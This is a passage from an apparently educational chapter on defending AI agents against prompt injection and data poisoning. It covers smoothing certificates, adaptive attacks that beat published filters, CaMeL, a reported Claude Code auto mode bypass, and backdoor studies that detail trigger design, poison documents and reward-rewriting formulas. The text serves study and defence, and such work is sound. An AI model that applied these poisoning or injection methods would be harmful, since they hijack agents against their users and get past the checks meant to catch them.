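can replace A as the most common answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations.

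The formula for R comes from the worst case. If the attacker moves the input by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by r. The attacker gains most when the boundaries between the network's answers are flat and at right angles to the move. Even then, A's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). A stays ahead as long as the first bound is larger than the second, and setting the two equal and solving for r gives R.

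Suppose a shopping agent compares two offers using 1,000 measurements, with σ = 0.5. If it picks the $425 seller on 90% of the noisy copies and the $450 seller on 10%, then R = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)) = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker who changes each measurement by 0.01 makes a change of length 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. This is less than R, so it can't alter the agent's choice.

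The linear agent that such an attack defeated earlier would get a much smaller certificate. Its 4-point lead for the cheaper seller is small compared with the effect of the noise, so it would pick that seller on only 60% of the copies. R is then about 0.13, and the attack makes a larger change than that. Smoothing doesn't repair this agent, but the owner can be certain that any change smaller than R is harmless.

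The method takes a lot of computation because the shares have to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to certify an answer with 99.9% confidence. On a standard collection of photographs, they certified correct answers for 49% of pictures against changes of length 0.5. Adding more noise lengthens the radius if the shares stay the same, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which brings the shares closer together.

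None of this carries over well to free text. The proof needs a measure of size under which small changes preserve meaning, but inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence. It's also unclear what adding normally distributed noise to words would mean. Researchers have certified some text classifiers against a limited number of word substitutions, much as other certificates cover a limited number of poisoned training examples. But a seller writes the whole page, so it isn't limited to replacing a few words. An agent also outputs a sequence of actions, and many different sequences could be acceptable, so there may be no single answer for a certificate to protect.

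### Ranking instructions by their source

Without a provable defence, developers rely on training the model to give some text less authority. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and any in a web page or a tool's output last. They trained a model on examples in which a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one and the answer ignores the lower-ranked one. They also included examples in which the lower-ranked instructions fit the task, so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore them all. An agent trained this way should still follow a seller's steps for returning a kettle when its user asks it to return one.

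The quality of adversarial training depends on the attacks in it, for text as for images. OpenAI now generates these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to resist GPT-Red's instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. This brings the inner search for attacks back into training, although a search through text can cover only a tiny part of what an attacker might write.

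The ranking remains a learned tendency, so an attacker can try to make a web page read like a message from the developer.

### Filters on what the agent reads and does

A filter is a separate program that checks the agent's inputs or its proposed actions. Input filters are often small language models trained on both harmless text and known injections. The owner can add one without retraining the agent, but it classifies text out of context. A planted note that company policy requires an extra step can look like any other office message, and a filter strict enough to catch it will also block many legitimate ones.

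An action filter has more information than an input filter, because it can compare the proposed action with the user's request. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses both in its auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's approval. One component checks incoming material and adds a warning when it detects a likely injection. Another blocks actions that look destructive or that don't match what the user wanted.

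The older safeguard, having a person approve each action, is weak. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of such requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but the difference between them and auto mode is large.

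Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the action filter. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the filter, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The improved filter caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended to new attacks, at least those from the same source. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

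### Why tests with fixed attacks mislead

Most developers of defences against prompt injection have tested them on collections of known attacks. A defence can pass such a test by blocking those attacks, but an attacker who meets the defence will try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using an adaptive attack designed for each.

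Their automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program generates candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the highest-scoring texts to produce the next candidates. In one version, a language model suggests the changes. In another, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

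Eight of the 12 defences appear in the table, including MELON, which looks for evidence that a planted instruction has taken effect. All eight are meant to stop prompt injection, as are two of the other four. The remaining two are meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
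| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and checks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

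With fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for Meta SecAlign. The adaptive rates come from different tests, so the table can't show which defence is best. Against StruQ, another defence that trains the model, the attack worked in every case tried, usually by imitating the system's own messages.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers as a group succeeded in all of them. A low success rate for an automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence would hold against a determined person.

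Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, when they attacked a filter, its confidence score after each attempt. A seller with one product page would have less. The researchers argue that a security test should assume a strong attacker. This makes sense for a defence sold as reliable, but the attackers' success rates don't predict how often ordinary sellers would succeed. Filters that failed these tests can still stop careless attackers.

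### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

All these defences need a model to recognise or resist an attack. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) instead assume that planted text may fool any model that reads it. Their system, CaMeL, restricts what a fooled model can do.

CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code. If a user asks for the cheapest offer below $500, the first model receives that request but none of the web pages. It writes code that fetches the offers, extracts each price, picks the lowest and places the order. The second model reads the pages, but it has no tools and can only fill in the values the code requires, such as a price.

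The interpreter runs the code and labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it. Before each action, it checks the labels against the owner's rules. One rule might allow the agent to send the user's address to the chosen seller but nobody else. The labels are needed because an attacker who can't add a step might still corrupt a value in a legitimate step, such as the address the agent sends a document to.

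A hidden line on a product page therefore can't add an action to the plan, however persuasive it is or however many versions the seller tries. This guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly and the owner has written suitable rules. Unlike a smoothing certificate, it doesn't require the attack to be small.

CaMeL is better at stopping a seller from stealing the user's data than at stopping it from winning a sale unfairly, because it does not guarantee that the values the second model reports are true. The hidden line could lead that model to report a price of $400 for the $450 offer, and the code would then choose that offer. Another check at checkout could catch the error. If the user asks for the "best" offer instead of the cheapest, the second model has to compare the descriptions, and the seller can influence its judgment directly.

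Separation also makes the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and processed nearly three times as much text. It has the most difficulty when the untrusted text contains the steps the agent needs to follow. For example, a user may want the agent to return a kettle by following the seller's instructions, which the design forbids. The system can ask the user to approve exceptions, but the more often it asks, the more it relies on users who approve almost every request.

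### A commissioned test and a targeted attack

The gap between fixed and targeted attacks appeared in a commercial product in August 2026. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and the result was the same for two other Claude models. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in a comparable mode of OpenAI's own programming agent.

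The attacks were new to the models but not adaptive, because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, which would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence if the attempts were independent. The ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent, however, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks of the kind tested.

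The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% with no extra safeguards, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi, set out to check the figure and published a very different one nineteen days after the announcement. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported an attack that made the agent run an outsider's code in 60% to 80% of attempts. The attack began when a user asked the agent to summarise a website. The sample was small. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) gives the counts as three successes in five runs for the main attack, and three in five and four in five for two versions of a second attack. Three in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about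 15%, which is still far from zero, to about 95%.

The two results don't contradict each other, because this attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios. It also differed from most attacks that filters look for. As Willison (2026) accepted after a reader pointed it out, the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The attacker had arranged the agent's surroundings so that its own reasonable decisions led to harm. An input filter had no command to detect, and an action filter that judged each step separately had nothing clearly wrong to flag. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

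*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the researcher auto mode was working as designed. According to Crosley, the company's reasoning is that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort filter, and that the real security boundary is isolation from the rest of the computer and limits on network access. The original announcement had also warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. A version released on 1 September stopped approving some kinds of action automatically, but Anthropic didn't claim in the release notes that this would have prevented the attack.

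Both wunderwuzzi and Willison recommend isolation. An agent that runs in a sealed-off environment, with no passwords in reach and few places to send data, can do only limited damage even when an attack succeeds. Isolation suits a programming agent better than a shopping agent, which can't do its job without access to sellers and a way to pay.

### Robustness figures in late 2026

The newest models resist known kinds of prompt injection much better than their predecessors. In OpenAI's tests of instructions planted in outside content, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack success rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. A smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, withstood 97.13%, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which takes the number from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's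 results.

OpenAI tests the model with attacks from GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker it uses in training, so the test may favour the model. The figure is also an average per query. OpenAI's separate test of whether users can obtain forbidden answers is closer to what a persistent attacker would do, because attackers can read the model's replies and change their strategy, and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt.

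Anthropic published how often attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the rate as 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% is a rate per query, which would grow to about 3% over 15 independent queries. The attacks also differ, so the Opus 5 and Astra figures don't show which model is more robust.

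*FrontierBreach*, by the security firm PromptArmor, compares models from several companies on the same test. It plants attacks modelled on real incidents in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports results with five tries. The attacks are prepared in advance and do not adapt to each model's responses. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, was at 10.0%. The margins of error are between two and four percentage points, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

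Three models have both a figure published by their developer and one from this benchmark.

| Model | Figure published by the developer | PromptArmor's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% per query | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% after 15 attempts | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% per query | 33.3% |

The benchmark's rates are at least five times as high in every row. PromptArmor advertises its attacks as the most successful against leading models, so it has reason to choose ones that are hard to resist. Both sets of figures show a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the progress is real even though the absolute rates depend heavily on the attacks.

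These tests mostly count serious harm. Trajectory Labs looked for irreversible actions such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data, and PromptArmor's targets include stolen data and ransomware. A page that persuades an agent to buy at $450 instead of $425 would probably not count as a successful attack in either test, although the user would overpay by $25.

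## Data poisoning: changing what an agent learns from

Most of the defences described so far protect an agent that would choose the $425 offer if nobody interfered, and they guard against text the agent reads while it works. An attacker who has changed the agent's training may not need any such text, because the model's parameters already favour the $450 seller. The owner could then search the record of everything the agent read and find no malicious text.

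### A problem on two levels

Let D be the developer's own training data and P the set of examples that the attacker adds. The developer trains on both, without knowing about P, and ends up with the parameters

θ*(P) = argmin over θ of Σ J(θ, x, y), summed over every example (x, y) in D and P

where J is again the model's error on an input x with the recorded answer y. The attacker looks for the set P that gives the largest value of

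A(θ*(P)), with at most k examples in P

where A measures how well the trained agent serves the attacker, and k is the number of examples the attacker can get into the data. The attacker's score depends only on the finished agent. A vicious-looking example is worth nothing if training doesn't pick it up.

Adversarial training has the same two levels in the opposite order, with the developer first picking parameters that will hold up against the attacker's best reply. In data poisoning, the attacker chooses the poisoned examples first, and the developer then trains on them. A drawback of moving first is that the developer can inspect both the data and the trained model when the attacker can no longer change the examples, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

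Solving the attacker's problem exactly would take a full training run for every candidate set P, so nobody does it. Most attackers in the research literature instead write examples of the behaviour they want and rely on training to make the agent copy it.

For a backdoor, A has to reward secrecy as well as success. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write this down for agents that act through tools. If τ(x) is the input x with the trigger added, f is the agent's response and p is the action the attacker wants, then

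attack success rate = Pr[f(τ(x); θ*) = p]

false-trigger rate = Pr[f(x; θ*) = p]

The attacker wants the first to be close to 1, the second to be close to 0, and the agent to do its ordinary work as well as a clean agent would.

### Changing behaviour everywhere, or only on cue

A seller could simply publish fake pages praising itself so that the model recommends it more often. Suppose the model's recommendations depend on the share of training pages about a seller that praise it. Adding 250 fake pages to 1,000 honest ones makes the fakes 20% of the total, but adding them to a million makes them only 0.025%. An obscure seller therefore needs far fewer fake pages than a famous one. Without a trigger to hide it, the bias is also easier to find by testing.

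Clean text does less to counteract a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger is a string of characters that appears nowhere in clean text, the model learns what should follow it only from the attacker's documents, and adding more clean text doesn't contradict them.

Some attacks fall in between and use an ordinary name as the trigger. Souly and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Wan and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A seller might use this method against a rival's brand.

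Some poisoned examples are also easier for a reviewer to spot than others. A simple program could reject a training case that labels $450 as the cheaper of two prices when it is the higher one. A more careful attacker supplies cases that are each defensible. For example, the seller could contribute a hundred comparisons that its offer fairly wins and leave out the ones it loses.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes something similar in coding agents that modify themselves to do better on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The researchers poisoned a benchmark about loading configuration files. Agents that had modified themselves to do better on it used permissive loading functions on new tasks, although a safer function would have been enough. The researchers designed a second poisoned benchmark to make agents write a specific backdoor into their code. The best-scoring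 agent included the backdoor in 12 of 30 new solutions, but several other combinations of agent and model never learned to include it.

The trigger can work even if it never appears in the training data. Souly and colleagues report that Bouaziz and colleagues used gradients to compute training text that taught a model to give a chosen response to a certain prompt. The text never included that prompt, so a developer who searched the data for it would not find it.

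### The 250-document result

Until 2025, researchers mostly measured poisoned pretraining data as a percentage of the total. In a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. If an attack requires a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker must supply more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the percentage matters.

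They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

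Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the text seems to draw on at each step. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means the text is visibly broken. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

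The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so about one token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. The table compares these 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the training data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
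|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If success depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, the attacker's work would grow with every new generation of models. Poisoning 0.1% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 million documents, which would require an organisation with many websites. If 250 documents are enough regardless of the dataset's size, one person could write them in a few weeks. A larger dataset then helps the attacker, because the developer collects text from more places and has more of it to check.

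Souly and colleagues suggest that in a larger model's training data the poison is diluted by more clean text, but the model also learns more from each example, so the two effects roughly cancel. They checked the finding with a different behaviour, switching a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German after the trigger. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the habit takes a certain number of separate updates. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

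Souly and colleagues tested two simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, because a model can show them after pretraining alone. This let them measure the poison's effect without first training each model into an assistant. The choice left open whether the poison would survive later stages of training, and whether 250 documents could teach a behaviour that a seller would pay for, such as buying from the wrong shop. They named harmful actions by agents as a case that might need more data.

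### From the web to a working agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that case. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on clean data only, to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. Since the attacker can replace that program at any time, one fixed command gives the attacker lasting control.

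The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact, in the style of a technical manual or a forum answer, and these worked far better. Hu and colleagues suggest that the imitated conversations teach a habit, which clean training on other conversations overwrites, whereas the plain statements teach a belief that nothing in the later training corrects. The plain statements are also harder to filter out, because they look like ordinary technical pages.

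The choice of trigger also mattered. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The user's own request supplies that path, so an attacker can target the company's computers without access to them. This trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned data.

When factual documents made up 0.1% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts containing a company path and 10.5% of those containing the rare string. For two smaller models, the company-path rates were 51.9% and 13.1%. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests. Clean training barely affected the backdoor, with a company-path rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training.

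These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the command in any of 32 attempts. An agent that issues the command in only 8% of attempts could reach the same 92.7%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The attack also used far more than 250 poisoned documents, as a share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 of these shorter ones. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish. So roughly the same amount of poison had a much weaker effect when the behaviour was a specific command and the model had clean training afterwards. Nobody has published a test that pairs so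 few documents with the stronger trigger, the company path, or repeated the experiment on a model of commercial size. The attack succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is a reason to expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable.

### Fine-tuning sets and practice tasks

Fine-tuning sets are smaller and developers choose their contents, but companies often buy them from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger followed the request. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service,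 though both models are now old.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so an attacker can't supply bad answers for it to copy but can supply the tasks. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added about 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming, where a program checks each answer. They didn't change the checker, and the reference answers were correct. But each poisoned task included a harmful request and was set up so that a model that refused the request wouldn't get the reward for the problem.

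After training, the models complied with harmful requests much more often when the trigger was present, but without it they were about as safe as models trained on clean tasks. To choose the 200 tasks, Guo and colleagues tried candidates on openly available models and kept those on which scores varied most between attempts. Training compares each attempt's score with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt scores the same.

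This trigger enables misuse rather than covert influence on the user, but a seller could apply the same idea to a shopping agent's practice tasks by making them easier to complete when the winning offer is its own. An attacker can also use false preference labels to influence an agent whose reward is based on people's judgments.

### Agents that learn by acting

A game-playing program or a robot may learn from episodes instead of documents. An episode records what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received at each step. An attacker who can edit these records can plant a trigger by adding a small mark to some observations and changing the rewards that go with them. This attack combines data poisoning with reward poisoning. The changed rewards make the agent prefer the attacker's chosen behaviour when the mark is present.

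The agent values an action by its immediate reward plus what it expects to earn later,

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

where s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the situation that follows. V is the total reward the agent expects from there on, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In early attacks, the attacker replaced r at marked steps with a fixed bonus, +c, if the agent had taken the target action, and a fixed penalty, −c, if it hadn't.

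Poisoning with fixed rewards can fail. Suppose an attacker wants a driving agent to brake hard whenever it sees a certain sticker, and sets the reward at 5 for braking and −5 for driving on. The agent can expect 10 points of later reward if it brakes and 40 if it drives on. Without discounting, braking is worth 15 in total and driving on is worth 35, so the agent keeps driving. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea proved in *SleeperNets* (NeurIPS 2024) that attacks with fixed rewards fail in some environments.

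Their own attack waits until an episode is over and then adjusts each poisoned reward to cancel what comes later. In simplified form, the attacker sets

r = ±c − γV(s′)

so that Q is +c for the target action and −c for anything else, whatever the future holds. In the driving example, braking is now worth 5 and driving on is worth −5. The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier, so that the agent doesn't learn to seek out or avoid places where the sticker appears. The researchers proved that the attack succeeds in the limit of perfect training. In six simulated environments it beat earlier attacks and left the agents' ordinary performance largely intact. The attacker does need to edit records on the machine that does the training, which makes this a job for an insider or someone who has already broken in.

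### Poisoned datasets and models for coding agents

Language-model agents learn from recorded episodes too. Developers collect sessions in which an agent completed a task and fine-tune a new model on them. Many users skip this training and download a finished model, or checkpoint, that a stranger has adapted. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

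Scanning a downloaded model for malicious code doesn't help against this kind of backdoor, because the backdoor is learned behavior rather than code (Microsoft, *detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

Syros and colleagues, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned model checkpoint. They started from about 2,400 recorded sessions of correctly solved programming tasks. In the poisoned versions, a trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a file search result, and the agent then issues the attacker's command. They paired each poisoned session with a clean version that lacked the trigger, so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger rather than to its surroundings. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on an ordinary user's computer. One of the three harmful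 commands they used deleted the user's working files.

| Poisoned sessions per 100 clean ones | Success on tasks like those in training | Success on unfamiliar software projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Above zero in some cases | 0% |
| 25 | 86% to 100% | 33% to 63% |
| 50 | 86% to 100% | 84% to 95% |

The first row comes from tests with one of the three commands. At ten poisoned sessions per hundred, about 240 sessions would be poisoned. That is close to the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish, yet the backdoor never worked outside familiar tasks. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the different results, but the figure of 250 clearly doesn't apply to every attack.

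At the highest rate, a quarter of the training data was poison, once the clean twins are counted. Slipping that much into another company's dataset would be difficult, but an attacker who does the training and gives away the result doesn't have to.

The poisoning made the models worse at ordinary tasks, which might have put users off. The smaller model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks then raised it to 35.6%, above the original model's score, while the attack success rate rose slightly to 96.2%. The gain came from this extra training, which the original model hadn't had, but someone choosing between the two by score would pick the poisoned one. The larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there, mainly because the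 model ran out of time more often.

Another weakness was that the attack relied on written reasoning that could have revealed it to a user. The models wrote out their reasoning before acting, and the reasoning in the poisoned sessions openly mentioned the trigger. When Syros and colleagues removed those mentions, success on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. Success also depended on the software around the model. The researchers had recorded the sessions in Claude Code, and in OpenAI's Codex the same models carried out the attack 37% and 63% of the time.

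### Backdoors without any training data

An attacker who can change a model's file can plant a backdoor without training the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 paper from Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues did this by editing fewer than ten neurons, the units in each layer of a network. They chose neurons that almost never activate and reset them to respond to a trigger. Each edited neuron then forces one token of the attacker's command into the output, so a short command needs only a few. Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent, came up with the central idea without human help in February 2026.

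Editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer made Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from Nvidia, write the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions containing the trigger and in none of the trigger-free sessions the researchers checked. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control. With six edited neurons, it wrote the command in 51% of sessions containing the trigger when the researchers tuned the edit on 23 example sessions, and in 84% when they used about 2,400. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) adds that the tests used a harmless command and measured how often the model wrote it, rather than carrying out a complete attack.

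Weight editing, like replacing a model with a poisoned copy, falls outside the four routes. It matters here because an edited model behaves like a poisoned one, and because clean data does not protect against such edits. An employee with access to the stored model could make the edit, as could someone who stole that employee's password.

### Laboratory results and real attacks

In all these experiments, the researchers poisoned models they were training or editing themselves. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has seen no attacker use the weight-editing technique. This is weak evidence of safety, because victims of a well-hidden backdoor would not know to report it.

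The first step of an attack on pretraining, getting poisoned text into the training data, looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that dataset builders take from Wikipedia. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set, which is a larger share than Hu and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Graf and colleagues, who found that planted content can get into realistic web-crawl datasets.

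Some attackers have targeted the users of a coding agent by tampering with its software, which is simpler than poisoning its training data. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. An Anthropic employee said that the versions on the company's own channels were unaffected. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses the tampered copy, which installed lasting remote login access. This was a backdoor in the older sense of the word, in ordinary software, so the attackers did not need to alter the model. Tampered software also works as soon as someone installs it, whereas an attacker who posts poisoned pages has to wait for a developer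 to collect them, train on them and release the result.

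## Finding and removing poisoned behaviour

To defend against poisoned data, a developer can reject suspicious examples before training, train in a way that limits what a few bad examples can do, or examine the finished model. A company that downloads someone else's model can only examine it.

### Records and filters

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping auditable records of what data went into a model and where it came from. In a 2025 case they describe, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model trained on the text, and users could then get past its safety restrictions. With a record of sources, a developer can leave out those that strangers can edit, although the record doesn't show whether a repository is poisoned. Once someone discovers an attack, the developer can also use the record to find which models trained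 on the text and what else came from the same place.

A filter that examines the examples themselves could probably catch the documents full of random tokens that Souly and colleagues used, but it would have more trouble with the manual-style statements that Hu and colleagues planted. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) points to experiments in which models picked up traits from innocent-looking data, or inferred a backdoor from examples that were each harmless. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that survives defences applied to the data.

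### Letting many models vote

A developer can also limit the effect of poison without identifying it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the developer sorts the training examples into groups, trains a separate model on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group using only that example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one group and at most one vote.

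Suppose n₁ models vote for the winning answer and n₂ for the runner-up. At worst, each poisoned example lands in a different group and turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. After ρ such examples, the winner still has at least n₁ − ρ votes and the runner-up has at most n₂ + ρ. The answer can't change as long as n₁ − ρ > n₂ + ρ, which means

ρ < (n₁ − n₂)/2

If 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 for the $425 seller, adding 199 poisoned examples could at most narrow the vote to 501 to 499, and a 200th could produce a tie. The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. Likewise, if the models that voted had already trained on up to 199 planted examples, removing those examples wouldn't change the answer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different group, so the guarantee covers only about 100 alterations.

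*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of their test pictures of handwritten digits against more than 500 added or removed training images. For small colour photographs, the number was nine. Photographs are harder to learn, so each model needs more examples and the developer can't split the data among as many models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is unavoidable. If a learner needs n clean examples to be accurate, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones in a set of N. If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence.

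For a large language model, n is enormous. Dividing 10 trillion tokens of text among 1,000 models would leave each with 10 billion, less than Souly and colleagues normally used to train a model with 600 million parameters. The developer would get 1,000 weak models and would have to run all of them for every word the agent wrote.

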